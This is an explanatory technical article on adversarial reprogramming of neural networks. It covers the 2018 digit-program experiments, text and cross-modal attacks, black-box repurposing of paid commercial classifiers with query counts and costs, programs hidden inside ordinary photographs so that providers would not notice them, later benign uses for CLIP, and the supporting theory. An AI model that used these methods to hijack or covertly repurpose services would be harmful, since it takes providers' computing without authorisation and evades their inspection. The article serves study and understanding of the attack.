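# Reprogramming attacks that take a machine learning system out of service

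## What a reprogramming attack is and what it means for a system to be out of service

Adversarial reprogramming is an attack that uses specially built inputs to make a trained machine learning model carry out a task of the attacker's choosing, without changing the model itself. *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks* (Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) named the attack and gave the first published demonstrations of it, on networks that classify photographs. Later security writers have counted it among the threats to availability, the assurance that authorised users can get a service when they need it. Experiments support the claim that an attacker can give a model a new task, but the evidence that legitimate users then lose their service is much weaker and consists mostly of scenarios, risk catalogues and comparisons with related attacks.

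### A deployed classifier and its users

Most of the work on reprogramming concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers have trained many image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with a list of 1,000 labels, many of them animals. The model calculates the label from the photograph using numbers called weights, or parameters. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separate two stages in a model's life. In the training stage, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model's labels fit a set of examples. In the deployment stage, the finished model handles new inputs.

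Many customers can share one deployed model. A cloud provider hosts it, and customers send pictures through a query interface and get back a label for each one, sometimes with a confidence score. Suppose a wildlife survey uses one such service to sort its camera-trap pictures, a photo archive uses it to tag uploads, and an attacker has opened an ordinary account.

It makes a large difference how much of the model the attacker can see. An attacker with white-box access can read the model's parameters, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs. Vassilev and colleagues reserve the term "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and call anything between that and black-box access "gray-box". Elsayed and colleagues assumed an attacker who could read the parameters while designing the attack. Running the attack afterwards requires only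 ordinary queries, so the attacker in the example could use the same kind of account as anyone else.

### Animal labels that stand for digits

Suppose an attacker wants to use an ImageNet classifier to read handwritten digits. Sorting photographs, which the model was built to do, is the original task, and reading digits is the adversarial task. The model has no labels for digits, so the attacker draws up a label mapping, a private table in which ten of the existing labels stand for the ten digits. Elsayed and colleagues paired labels with digits arbitrarily, using the first ten labels on the ImageNet list, all of them animals. They used the same ten labels for another task, counting the squares in a picture, where "white shark" stood for three squares and "ostrich" for ten.

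The attacker also needs a picture that contains the digit and steers the model towards the right animal. In the experiments, the digit was a small image, 28 pixels on a side, in the middle of a much larger one. A pattern that the researchers had computed beforehand, called the adversarial program, filled the space around it. The program stays the same for every digit, so the attacker can use it without knowing which digit the picture shows. The attacker puts a new digit in the middle, the classifier returns the name of an animal, and the attacker looks the animal up in the table.

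Elsayed and colleagues put the idea in general form. Write $f$ for the function that the deployed model computes and $g$ for the function that the attacker would like to compute on some input $\tilde{x}$. The attacker finds a transformation $h_f$ that turns $\tilde{x}$ into a valid input for the model, here by placing the digit inside the program, and a transformation $h_g$ that turns the model's output back into an answer, here the label mapping. Reprogramming succeeds to the extent that

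$$h_g(f(h_f(\tilde{x}))) = g(\tilde{x}).$$

The attack leaves the model's own function $f$, in the middle of this expression, unchanged, unlike transfer learning, in which an engineer may change the parameters to adapt a trained network to a new task. The two outer steps need little computation and run on the attacker's computer, while nearly all of the calculation runs on the provider's. For this reason, Elsayed and colleagues called theft of computing resources the most direct harm. Their example is an attacker who uses the classifier behind a cloud photo service to solve image captchas and open spam accounts.

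### Other attacks on the same system

Several better-known attacks target the same kind of system but differ in what the attacker alters and hopes to gain.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reprogramming | The attacker's own queries, which all carry the same program | Correct answers to a task the model was not built for |
| Evasion | An input to the original task | A wrong answer to that input |
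| Poisoning | The training data | A model that misbehaves after deployment |
| Model theft | Nothing; the attacker sends queries and records the outputs | A working copy of the model |
| Flooding | The volume of traffic | Congestion that shuts other users out |

Evasion is the attack most similar to reprogramming, since it also works through inputs to a finished model. An evasion attacker might doctor a stop sign so that a car's vision system labels it as a speed limit sign. The attack works because the car acts on the wrong label. In reprogramming, the label's usual meaning is irrelevant, and only the attacker needs to see it. Evasion attacks can also use a fixed pattern that works on many inputs. Elsayed and colleagues cite an earlier "adversarial patch", which pushes a classifier towards one set answer, such as "toaster", whatever else is in view. An adversarial program has to do more,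 because the classifier's output must vary correctly with the digit in the middle. However, the program can be as large and conspicuous as the attacker likes, whereas most evasion attacks keep the change small.

Poisoning happens earlier, during training, and can affect anyone who later uses the model. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue from Microsoft and Harvard, describes an experiment on a model that predicts doses of the anticoagulant warfarin. Researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8 percent, which changed the dose by about 75 percent for half of the patients without any tampering with those patients' inputs.

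In another case in the same catalogue, researchers copied a credit-risk model hosted on BigML, a commercial platform, with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. A model thief no longer needs the provider after making a copy, but a reprogramming attacker has no copy and must query the provider for every answer. This is one reason to take the drain on the provider's resources seriously.

Flooding is the oldest of these methods and the least specific to machine learning, since the content of the queries hardly matters as long as there are enough of them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a subtler method, the energy-latency attack, which needs only black-box access and uses inputs that take the model an unusual amount of time or energy to process. A reprogramming query need not be unusually demanding. Many image classifiers do the same amount of arithmetic on every picture, so a digit inside an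 adversarial program takes them about as much computation as an ordinary photograph.

A login check does little against reprogramming. Siva Kumar and colleagues point out that the attacker needs no special privileges and breaks no technical rule of access, because the crafted queries arrive the same way a legitimate user's do. They conclude the same about evasion, poisoning and model theft.

### Looser uses of the word

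Some security documents apply "reprogramming" to almost any manipulation that diverts a model from its purpose. *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a set of threat assessments for advanced nuclear reactors, uses "adversarial reprogramming" for an attack on a surveillance camera in which a thief manipulates the video so that he can step into view without setting off the alarm. By the definitions above, this is evasion, because the thief wants a wrong answer on the model's existing task and isn't giving it a new one. *Projects*, from the CEADS laboratory at Idaho State University, similarly describes adversarial reprogramming as small changes to inputs that cause a targeted misclassification.

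The word "reprogramming" is also used for changes to the model itself. *Model Tampering with Trojan Horses and Model Reprogramming* (Sotiropoulos, 2024), a chapter of a handbook on AI security, groups reprogramming with Trojan horses, which are models that carry hidden malicious behaviour. The chapter is in the handbook's part on attacks against model development, which takes place before any customer sends a query.

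This second, looser use of the term matters more for availability, because an attacker who can edit the weights can directly spoil the service for everyone. An example in the *Machine Learning Attack Series*, from the computer security blog Embrace The Red, does this by changing a single stored number, setting the bias in the last layer of an image classifier to 100. The model then labels the test image a husky with a score of 86 percent, and the blog expects it to label practically any other picture a husky too. That makes the model useless to every user, and the attacker needs no further queries. Examples like this don't show what an attacker could do through inputs alone. In the strict sense of the term, which comes from Elsayed and colleagues, the attacker chooses the task and leaves the weights unchanged, and the effect on other users is in doubt.

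### Three ways of being out of service

Security engineers usually sort harms under confidentiality, integrity and availability. The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* explains that attackers may try to access private information (confidentiality), manipulate the system's data or decisions (integrity), or take the whole system down (availability). A stolen credit-risk model is a breach of confidentiality, and a misread stop sign is a breach of integrity.

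Integrity and availability are hard to separate in machine learning. A model that returns worthless labels at full speed can appear to be working in a monitoring tool but is useless to its customers. Two documents can classify the same damaged model differently, depending on how they define availability. Vassilev and colleagues define an availability breakdown broadly, as deliberate interference with other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services, and they include certain poisoning attacks. Siva Kumar and colleagues define availability as an assurance that the system is accessible to authorised parties. They classify poisoning only as an integrity attack, although they note that one variety aims at an effect like denial of service.

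Asking what the users have lost is more informative. In a loss of capacity, hostile queries use up the service's resources, so it slows, stops or exhausts its budget, although the model remains as accurate as before. The wildlife survey in the example would wait minutes for labels that used to take a second, or would have none of its monthly allowance left.

A system that loses its function keeps running, perhaps at its normal speed, but no longer performs its original task for the people who rely on it. If every camera-trap picture came back labelled as a husky, the survey would have a working connection but no usable results. The failure has to be broad or lasting enough that users can no longer get the job done, so a single wrong label does not count. How much failure that takes depends on the job. A tagging error that could be acceptable in a photo archive might be unacceptable in a system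 that controls access to a building.

In a withdrawal, the operator or an automatic safeguard switches the system off in response to an attack or its effects. This can happen even if the attacker damaged nothing that users would have noticed. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists the operational disruption of replacing and reverifying a model among the consequences of tampering with it. Strict reprogramming leaves the weights intact, so the operator would have nothing to replace, but might still shut down the service while investigating, or because the attacker's use of it broke the provider's own rules.

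### The next user's query

Suppose the wildlife survey sends the classifier a picture of a fox at nine o'clock and gets back "red fox". Over the next hour, the attacker runs ten thousand handwritten digits through the same classifier, each embedded in the adversarial program. When the survey sends its picture again at ten, the answer is still "red fox", because the label depends only on the picture and the weights, and the attacker has changed neither. In the notation above, $f(x)$ stays the same whatever the attacker submits.

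An adversarial program is part of each query, and its effect ends with that query. The word "reprogramming" is misleading here because reprogramming a computer normally changes it for the next user too. Elsayed and colleagues also note that the attacker gains no access to the host computer, so there is no obvious way to get from the repurposed model to the systems around it.

The attacker can therefore succeed completely while no other user loses anything. An outage requires something more. The hostile queries might be numerous enough to crowd out other users' queries. The attacker's pattern might appear in an input that other people depend on, such as the view of a shared camera. The provider might train the model further on what users send, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay. That would change the weights and turn the attack into poisoning. Or the operator might discover the misuse and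 shut the system down.

Writers who list reprogramming as a threat to availability do not always supply this extra step. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify the attack as compromising both integrity and availability, but their example is the captcha scheme, in which the photo service, as described, keeps serving its other customers. The integrity label also fits poorly with their own definition, under which only authorised parties can modify the system, because the strict attacker modifies only a query. The index of attacks that Vassilev and colleagues compiled six years later has no entry for reprogramming.

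Anyone who claims that reprogramming can take a system out of service must show both that the model performed the attacker's task and that some further mechanism deprived legitimate users of capacity, a function or the whole system. The 2018 experiments tested whether models could be repurposed and were not designed to measure the effects on other users.

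## Experiments that gave trained classifiers a new task

Nobody could draw an adversarial program by hand, so Elsayed and colleagues found theirs with the usual procedure for training a network, but they kept the network's weights fixed and adjusted the picture instead. Between 2018 and 2021, other researchers extended the method to text, DNA sequences and commercial services whose weights they could not see. Much of the recent work uses the same method for legitimate purposes, to adapt a model to a new job with little computation.

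### Building the digit program

Inception V3, one of the six networks in the 2018 study, takes colour pictures of 299 × 299 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so a picture is a list of 268,203 numbers, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The digit takes up 28 × 28 × 3 = 2,352 of them, and the attacker can set the other 265,851 freely.

The attacker stores the adjustable numbers in an array $W$ with the same shape as the picture and computes the adversarial program from it:

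$$P = \tanh(W \odot M).$$

$M$ is a mask, an array that contains 0 in the middle of the picture, where the digit goes, and 1 everywhere else, and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The function $\tanh$ squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the program remains a valid picture however large the entries of $W$ become. The product is 0 where the mask is 0, and $\tanh(0)$ is 0, so the program does not change the digit. Elsayed and colleagues used the mask only to make the program's effect easier to see, and the attack would work without it.

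The finished query is the sum of two pictures,

$$X_{adv} = \tilde{X} + P,$$

where $\tilde{X}$ has the digit in the middle and zeros around it. This sum is the transformation $h_f$ from the general formula for reprogramming.

The label mapping stays fixed throughout. Write $\ell(y)$ for the ImageNet label that stands for the digit $y$, and suppose that "ostrich" stands for 9. The attacker has a training set of digits with known answers and wants the network to give "ostrich" a high probability whenever the digit in the middle is a 9. The best program is the one that minimises a loss, averaged over the training digits:

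$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \left( -\log \Pr(\ell(y) \mid X_{adv}) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_F^2 \right).$$

The logarithmic term penalizes wrong answers. If the network gives "ostrich" a probability of 2 percent for an image of a 9, the term is about 3.9, and at 90 percent it falls to about 0.1. The other term is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $W$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, which was 0.05 for this network. This term discourages extreme values, which might fit the training digits closely but fail on new ones.

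The attacker calculates how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the loss. This calculation, called backpropagation, works backwards through the network's layers and needs the weights, so the original method requires white-box access. The attacker then moves every number slightly in the direction that reduces the loss and repeats with another batch of digits. For Inception V3, Elsayed and colleagues took 60,000 steps on four graphics processors, with batches of 100 digits. If each processor took its own batch, as in their counting experiment, the network processed about 24 million pictures before the program was ready.

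All of these experiments used downloaded copies of public networks. An attacker who builds a program this way does not query the provider until the program is finished.

### How well the repurposed networks performed

The researchers tested each program on digits they had not used to build it. They also built programs for counting squares and for classifying images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Every task had ten possible answers, so guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

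| Network | Squares | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Shuffled digits | Digits, with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 99.9 | 97.5 | 69.1 | 97.1 | 45.4 |
| Inception V4 | 99.99 | 96.5 | 66.8 | 97.2 | 18.6 |
| Inception-ResNet V2 | 99.9 | 97.4 | 67.2 | 96.8 | 11.4 |
| ResNet V2 152 | 97.6 | 95.3 | 62.1 | 96.9 | 10.3 |
| ResNet V2 101 | 98.4 | 96.6 | 63.0 | 96.8 | 17.6 |
| ResNet V2 50 | 99.7 | 95.0 | 58.6 | 97.2 | 93.3 |

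The programs did well on all six networks at counting squares and reading digits, which are easy tasks for machine learning. CIFAR-10 was harder, and the best result was 69.1 percent. Elsayed and colleagues would expect a result close to that from a fully connected network, an older and simpler design. They could not tell whether a program of this kind is too limited for the task or whether their optimisation had failed to find a better one.

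The researchers shuffled the digits to test whether the attack depends on their resemblance to photographs. A network trained on photographs learns to detect edges and shapes, which digits also have, so the attack might reuse those detectors. The researchers rearranged the pixels of every digit in the same random order, which left no visible strokes. Accuracy barely changed, and on four of the six networks it rose slightly, so the resemblance cannot be the main reason the attack works.

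The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones. Four of the networks scored below 20 percent, which suggests that the original training matters. Elsayed and colleagues cautioned that random weights may instead be badly scaled, which would make a good program harder to find. The ResNet 50 result gives their caution some support, because a program still got that network to classify 93.3 percent of the digits correctly with random weights. The attack does need nonlinearity, because in a purely linear model the program could only push every answer in the same direction.

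The downloaded networks had no other users, so these figures measure only accuracy on the attacker's task.

### A hardened network and hidden programs

In 2018 the most common defence against doctored images was adversarial training, in which developers add such images to the training data with their correct labels. Elsayed and colleagues reprogrammed a version of Inception V3 trained this way, and it classified digits with 97.52 percent accuracy, compared with 97.53 percent for the ordinary version.

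The comparison covers only one network and one task, and the program for the hardened network had more optimisation steps (100,000 instead of 60,000) and a weaker penalty on large values. Even so, the results show no clear sign of protection. The researchers suggest that adversarial training prepares a network only for small changes, and that its benefits may not carry over from the original kind of data to the attacker's.

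The programs in these experiments looked like coloured noise around a digit, which a person would notice at once. The researchers therefore tried to make them less conspicuous, again using Inception V3 and digits. Very small programs and faint, almost invisible ones still worked, but with lower accuracy.

They also hid the whole task inside an ordinary photograph. They shuffled the digit's pixels together with the mask, combined them with the program, and shrank the result with a small factor $\alpha$:

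$$P_X = \alpha \tanh\left(\text{shuffle}(\tilde{X}) + W \odot \text{shuffle}(M)\right).$$

They then added $P_X$ to the same ImageNet photograph for every digit and clipped any values outside the valid range. The resulting pictures look much like the original photograph, but the network's labels still indicate the hidden digit, though less accurately than before. A provider who glanced through the queries would seem to see the same photograph repeated.

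### Text classifiers

The 2018 method adds numbers to a picture. Nothing similar is possible with words, because a text classifier accepts only entries from a fixed vocabulary. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Text Classification Neural Networks*, Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2018) instead used a kind of learned codebook that translates the attacker's text into words in that vocabulary.

For each position $i$ in the attacker's text, the codebook looks at a window of $k$ neighbouring tokens (words or letters). Each token in the window contributes a learned score for every word in the classifier's vocabulary. In the paper's notation,

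$$h_i = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \theta\left[j,\, t_{i + \lfloor k/2 \rfloor - j}\right], \qquad \pi_i = \text{softmax}(h_i),$$

where $t$ is the attacker's text, $\theta$ holds the learned scores, and the softmax function turns the total scores $h_i$ into probabilities $\pi_i$. The program then draws a word at random according to those probabilities. With a window of five, a program that feeds surnames to a classifier of questions has 5 × 66 × 1,205 scores, or roughly 400,000, since the surnames use 66 different characters and the classifier knows 1,205 words.

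The classifier in this example had learned to sort English questions by the type of answer they call for, such as a person, a place or an abbreviation. The attacker wanted to use it to tell whether a surname was Dutch, Scottish, Polish, Korean or Portuguese. Given the surname "Hong", the attacker's program produced the text "sport cremat substance university is off". The classifier labeled this as a question about an entity, and the label mapping translated "entity" as Korean, the correct answer. The text is gibberish, but some of the program's word choices make sense, such as "who", which tended to appear in texts meant for the "human" class.

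Neekhara and colleagues built programs under two conditions. In the white-box version, they used the classifier's weights and temporarily replaced each discrete word with a blend of words so that backpropagation could work. In the black-box version, they saw only the label that the classifier returned. They gave the program a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and used reinforcement learning to make the rewarded word choices more likely. The black-box method still assumes that the attacker knows the classifier's vocabulary.

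They tried this on three text classifier designs, with three adversarial tasks. For each task, the table compares the best accuracy of any reprogrammed classifier, in percent, with the accuracy of two kinds of network that they trained directly on that task.

| Adversarial task | Reprogrammed, white-box | Reprogrammed, black-box | Small network trained directly | Best full network trained directly |
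|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of surnames (5 classes) | 99.7 | 93.5 | 71.5 | 99.9 |
| Type of question (6 classes) | 97.6 | 95.0 | 83.8 | 98.3 |
| Mood of Arabic tweets (2 classes) | 88.3 | 84.0 | 74.8 | 88.8 |

The small network serves as a control. Its single layer has about the same structure as the codebook, so it shows roughly how much of the task the program could do by itself. The white-box attacks beat it in all 15 combinations of classifier and task, which suggests that the reprogrammed classifier did a meaningful part of the task. The black-box attacks were less reliable. One of them sorted only 68.6 percent of the questions correctly, well below the small network, and the researchers found that this version needed careful tuning.

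Their tests on untrained classifiers gave mixed results, as the 2018 tests on images had. Some did no better than chance, but a film-review classifier with random weights judged the mood of Arabic tweets with 84.3 percent accuracy, compared with 87.0 percent after training. For a task this simple, the attacker seems to gain little from what the classifier has learned.

### Image classifiers that read text and DNA

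The experiment with shuffled digits had suggested that an attacker could make a network work on a completely different kind of data. Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* by making four image classifiers work on text and genetic sequences. Three were convolutional networks like those in the earlier study. The fourth was a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and processes them much as a language model processes words.

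The program in this attack is a set of small image tiles, one for each word in the attacker's vocabulary or each base in a DNA sequence. The attacker looks up the tile for each token and places the tiles in order on a canvas of 384 by 384 pixels. With the smallest tiles, 16 pixels on a side, the canvas holds 576 tokens. The researchers used the classifier's weights to learn the tiles and assigned ten ImageNet labels to each answer, rather than one.

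In one task, the attacker had to find the points in a DNA sequence where coding and non-coding stretches meet. The reprogrammed vision transformer was right in 95.3 percent of cases, compared with 93.3 percent for the best network the researchers trained directly for the task. On another DNA task, the reprogrammed model reached 82.6 percent and the directly trained network 86.8 percent. These results are the more impressive ones because both tasks depend on the order of the bases, and simple counting does badly on them.

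The results on ordinary text are less informative. A reprogrammed EfficientNet, one of the convolutional networks, classified 87.3 percent of film reviews correctly, but a simple method based on word frequencies classified 88.5 percent correctly. Among the reprogrammed networks, a vision transformer with random weights scored highest on that task.

Neekhara and colleagues also tested an attacker who had access to the scores for only three ImageNet labels. They replaced the usual label table with a second learned transformation, and the vision transformer sorted encyclopedia abstracts into 14 topics with 96.3 percent accuracy. In another version, they hid the tiles in a photograph, changing no pixel by more than a tenth of its range. The vision transformer's accuracy hardly changed on the first DNA task (95.1 percent) but fell to 76.6 percent on the second.

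An attacker who wants to steal computing power needs the program to use less computation than a model that could do the whole task. The researchers timed both on a sequence of 500 tokens. On an ordinary processor, arranging the tiles took 7.9 milliseconds, while two directly trained text classifiers took 162 and 383 milliseconds. On a graphics processor, the times were 0.2, 13.9 and 2.2 milliseconds. The program is clearly faster, but it saves the attacker less than half a second of computation per text, which is a weak motive for anyone who could train a small classifier instead. The attack makes more sense for someone who can't train a good model, for example because they have too few training examples.

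### Paying customers of commercial services

In *Transfer Learning without Knowing*, Tsai, Chen and Ho (2020) reprogrammed classifiers that they could reach only through queries, using them to diagnose medical conditions from small collections of images. Their experiment is the most similar to an attack on a deployed service, although they presented it as a useful technique for researchers with little data.

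Without the weights, an attacker can't calculate directly how each number in the program affects the loss, but can estimate it by trial and error. The attacker sends a picture with the current program, then sends the same picture with several slightly altered versions of the program, and notes how much the loss changes each time. If $L(W)$ is the loss with the current program, the estimate from $q$ random alterations is

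$$\bar{g}(W) = \frac{1}{q} \sum_{j=1}^{q} b \cdot \frac{L(W + \beta U_j) - L(W)}{\beta} \, U_j.$$

Each $U_j$ is a random direction of length 1, $\beta$ is a small step (0.01 in the experiments), and $b$ is a scaling constant. Each direction that raises the loss shifts the update away from it, and each one that lowers the loss shifts the update towards it. A larger $q$ makes the estimate more accurate but requires more queries, since each training picture takes $q + 1$ queries every time it is used. The service must also return confidence scores, because a bare label would usually stay the same after such a small change.

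Tsai and colleagues first tested the method on public ImageNet networks, which they treated as black boxes. One task was to recognise autism from maps of the correlations between brain regions, using data from 503 people with the condition and 531 without it. A reprogrammed ResNet 50 was right in 70.3 percent of cases, compared with 73.0 percent with access to the weights. The difference was also small on retinal scans (79.3 and 80.5 percent) and skin lesions (81.7 and 82.1 percent).

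The researchers also fine-tuned the same network conventionally, by changing its weights, and it reached only 52.9 percent on the autism data, hardly better than guessing. Reprogramming's large lead over fine-tuning may be due more to the difficulty of fine-tuning a large network on about a thousand examples than to the strength of reprogramming. The better of two specialised methods from the literature scored 69.4 percent.

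The researchers then used two commercial services, paying for every query. Clarifai offered ready-made classifiers that flag nudity, drugs and gore. Microsoft Custom Vision trained a classifier on pictures that a customer uploaded, and the researchers used it to create one for traffic signs.

| Service and original task | New task | $q$ | Queries | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifai, "not safe for work" filter | Autism | 15 | 12,800 | $14.24 | 64.0% |
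| Clarifai, "not safe for work" filter | Autism | 25 | 24,000 | $23.20 | 65.7% |
| Clarifai, content moderation | Autism | 15 | 11,900 | $13.52 | 65.1% |
| Clarifai, content moderation | Autism | 25 | 23,800 | $23.04 | 67.3% |
| Clarifai, content moderation | Retinal disease | 15 | 15,200 | $18.24 | 71.0% |
| Clarifai, content moderation | Retinal disease | 25 | 26,400 | $31.68 | 72.8% |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 1 | 1,860 | $3.72 | 48.2% |
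| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 5 | 5,580 | $11.16 | 62.3% |
| Microsoft, traffic signs | Autism | 10 | 10,230 | $20.46 | 67.8% |

For the last of these runs, the paper's text gives an accuracy of 69.15 percent, while its table gives 67.8 percent. The difference doesn't affect the conclusion that a customer with an ordinary account could make a content filter perform a medical classification its provider never intended, for about the price of a restaurant meal.

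The method needed few queries. The best Microsoft run used 10,230, exactly 11 for each of the 930 training pictures in the autism task, which corresponds to a single pass through the training data with ten alterations per picture. With $q$ set to 1, the method did slightly worse than a coin toss. Nearly all of the expense is in building the program, since each new picture afterwards takes one query, which cost roughly a tenth of a cent at Clarifai and a fifth of a cent at Microsoft.

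On the autism task, the reprogrammed services did much better than a network trained from scratch, which scored about 52 percent. On retinal scans, a network trained from scratch scored 73.4 percent, slightly more than the reprogrammed Clarifai classifier, but that network had twice as many training pictures. It isn't clear how much the Clarifai classifier contributed to the retinal diagnosis.

The paper provides limited evidence about availability because Tsai and colleagues reported accuracy, query counts and expenses, but not response times or any effect on other customers. The traffic-sign classifier was their own, so nobody else depended on it. The Clarifai classifiers were public products, but the researchers paid the normal price for their queries. Whether 24,000 queries burden a service depends on its capacity and how quickly they arrive.

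### From attack to adaptation method

Much of the literature has since dropped the word "adversarial". Researchers now usually say "model reprogramming", or "visual reprogramming" when the inputs are pictures, and they mean adapting a model that they are entitled to use. The survey *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) traces this change. The sensitivity to inputs that makes networks easy to fool also makes them easy to redirect, and learning a pattern for the input takes far less computation than retraining a model with billions of weights.

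The preferred model for this work is CLIP, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021. One of its networks turns a picture into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and CLIP scores how well the two lists match. To sort pictures of aircraft, a user writes a description of each type and assigns each picture to the type whose description scores best. The user can name the new classes in words, so the arbitrary table matching animals to digits is no longer necessary.

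Researchers still use the learned pattern around the picture, now called a "visual prompt". Earlier methods for CLIP trained one prompt on all the descriptions at once. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Model Reprogramming for CLIP via Decoupling Visual Prompts*, argued that a single prompt cannot capture colour, shape and texture together. They trained several prompts on different groups of descriptions and learned how much weight to give each prompt for each class.

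Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reprogramming Vision-Language Models via Structured Prompt Reparameterization*, returned to a single pattern and put more of the learning at the output. Their method learns which classes CLIP tends to confuse, such as two similar aircraft, and corrects the scores. They compared it with older methods on 11 collections of pictures, from pets to satellite images, with only 16 training pictures per class. The figures for the older methods came from Cai and colleagues. With a mid-sized version of CLIP, average accuracy was 74.4 percent for a pattern laid over the whole picture, 76.5 percent for a frame of learned noise (the method most similar to the 2018 program), 79.7 percent for the method with several patterns, and 82.7 percent for the new method.

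The researchers also removed parts of their method to see which ones mattered. Without the learned input pattern, average accuracy fell from 82.7 to 78.0 percent. Accuracy on one set of satellite images dropped from 92.7 to 58.5 percent, while accuracy on flowers rose by 0.1 percentage points. Removing the correction between classes at the output lowered the average to 77.9 percent. The two parts therefore contributed about equally to average accuracy, whereas in the 2018 attack only the input program was learned and the output table was arbitrary.

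This kind of reprogramming would be of limited use to an outsider attacking a service. The method of Li and colleagues trains its pattern by backpropagation through CLIP's image network, then replaces the text side with a simple classifier that works on the network's internal representation of the picture. This is easy for someone with a copy of the model, but a customer who receives only labels can't do it. The benchmark results are evidence that reprogramming works on larger models and harder tasks than those of 2018, but they come from people running their own copies.

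### Current general-purpose models

A survey by Ye and colleagues groups reprogramming with two techniques for language models. In prompt tuning, a developer trains a string of numbers and inserts it alongside the user's text. In in-context learning, a user includes a few worked examples in the request. All three methods redirect a model without changing its weights, and all fit the survey's definition of reprogrammability. The survey also finds that larger models need less translation at the output, since a large language model can usually state the answer in words, with no table of labels.

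If ordinary prompting counts as reprogramming, the concept of a reprogramming attack is much less meaningful for general-purpose models. Reading digits is outside the one task an ImageNet classifier was built for, but a chatbot that accepts pictures was built to do what its users ask, including reading a digit. An attacker can still give a chatbot a new task if its operator has confined it to a narrow job, such as answering questions about train tickets, though the attacker would probably try plain language before computing a pattern of noise.

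There is also some evidence that the old technique works less well on such models. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026), a paper on adapting models that users can reach only through queries, reports a test on satellite images with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that handles text and pictures. Methods that search for a program through repeated queries rely on the model's answers changing when the noise does. GPT-4o's answers hardly changed, and its written reasoning showed that it recognised the scene underneath the noise, so the search had little to guide it.

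That paper's alternative method queries the service once to prepare a local model, and then does all the reprogramming on that model. It improved on GPT-4o's unaided accuracy by 27.8 percent, while the other methods made little progress. On Clarifai, the service that Tsai and colleagues had used six years earlier, it reached 83.2 percent accuracy for $0.20. BlackVIP, which keeps querying the service throughout, cost $67.30 and was less accurate.

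The test used one collection of images and a model that is no longer current, so it can't show that newer models are immune. It also covered only programs found through queries, and a program computed from the weights of an openly published model might do better. At about a dollar per thousand queries, roughly what Clarifai charged in 2020, BlackVIP's bill would pay for about 67,000 queries and the local method's for about 200. A customer who wants a new task done cheaply now has good reason to send the provider very few queries, and the provider's other users would be unlikely to notice them.

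## Theory of when inputs alone can change a network's task

A program does not change the model, so it can only work if the model processes the rest of the input differently when the program is present, which neural networks can do but linear models cannot. Researchers have found it harder to explain why programs succeed on some networks and fail on others, and they disagree most about how much the network's training matters.

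### What a program can do to a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input value by a fixed weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Elsayed and colleagues divide the input of such a model into the attacker's data $\tilde{x}$ and the program $\theta$, and divide the weights $v$ to match. The total is then

$$v^\top x = v_{\tilde{x}}^\top \tilde{x} + v_\theta^\top \theta.$$

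The program appears only in the last term, which doesn't depend on the data. It can raise or lower every total by the same amount, which makes one answer more common, but it can't change the weights on the data.

Suppose a model receives two data values, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and one program value $p$. Its score is $2a + b - p$, and it answers "yes" when the score is above 1.5. Ordinary users leave $p$ at 0, so the model answers "yes" exactly when $a$ is 1. An attacker wants it to answer "yes" exactly when $b$ is 1 instead.

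| $a$ | $b$ | Linear, $p=0$ | Linear, $p=1$ | Nonlinear, $p=0$ | Nonlinear, $p=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

In the linear model, changing $p$ moves all four scores together, so their order stays the same. The two cases with $b=1$ have the second-lowest and the highest scores, so no threshold separates them from the other two. Swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" doesn't help.

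The same score equals $b + p + 2(a - p)$. The nonlinear model replaces $a - p$ with $\max(0, a - p)$, using the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard part of neural networks. When $p$ is 0, the two models give identical scores. When $p$ is 1, the unit outputs 0 for either value of $a$, so the model's answer depends only on $b$. One nonlinear unit is therefore enough for the program to change which part of the data determines the answer.

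The argument also holds if the attacker adds the program to the data instead of placing it alongside. If there are several labels, the program adds a separate constant to each label's score, but the weights on the data still don't change. The attacker can therefore use a linear model only for a task whose classes its weights already separate. Evasion is easier in this respect, because shifting the score may be enough to produce a wrong answer.

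### A proof for networks with random weights

Englert and Lazić (2022), in *Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited*, proved that suitable programs exist even for some networks that nobody has trained. Their network takes $d$ input values, passes them through one layer of $k$ ReLU units, or neurons, and produces one output:

$$\mathcal{N}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} a_j \max(0,\, w_j^\top x).$$

The entries of each $w_j$ are independent Gaussian random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. Each $a_j$ is $1/\sqrt{k}$ or $-1/\sqrt{k}$ with equal probability. The sign of the output is the network's answer.

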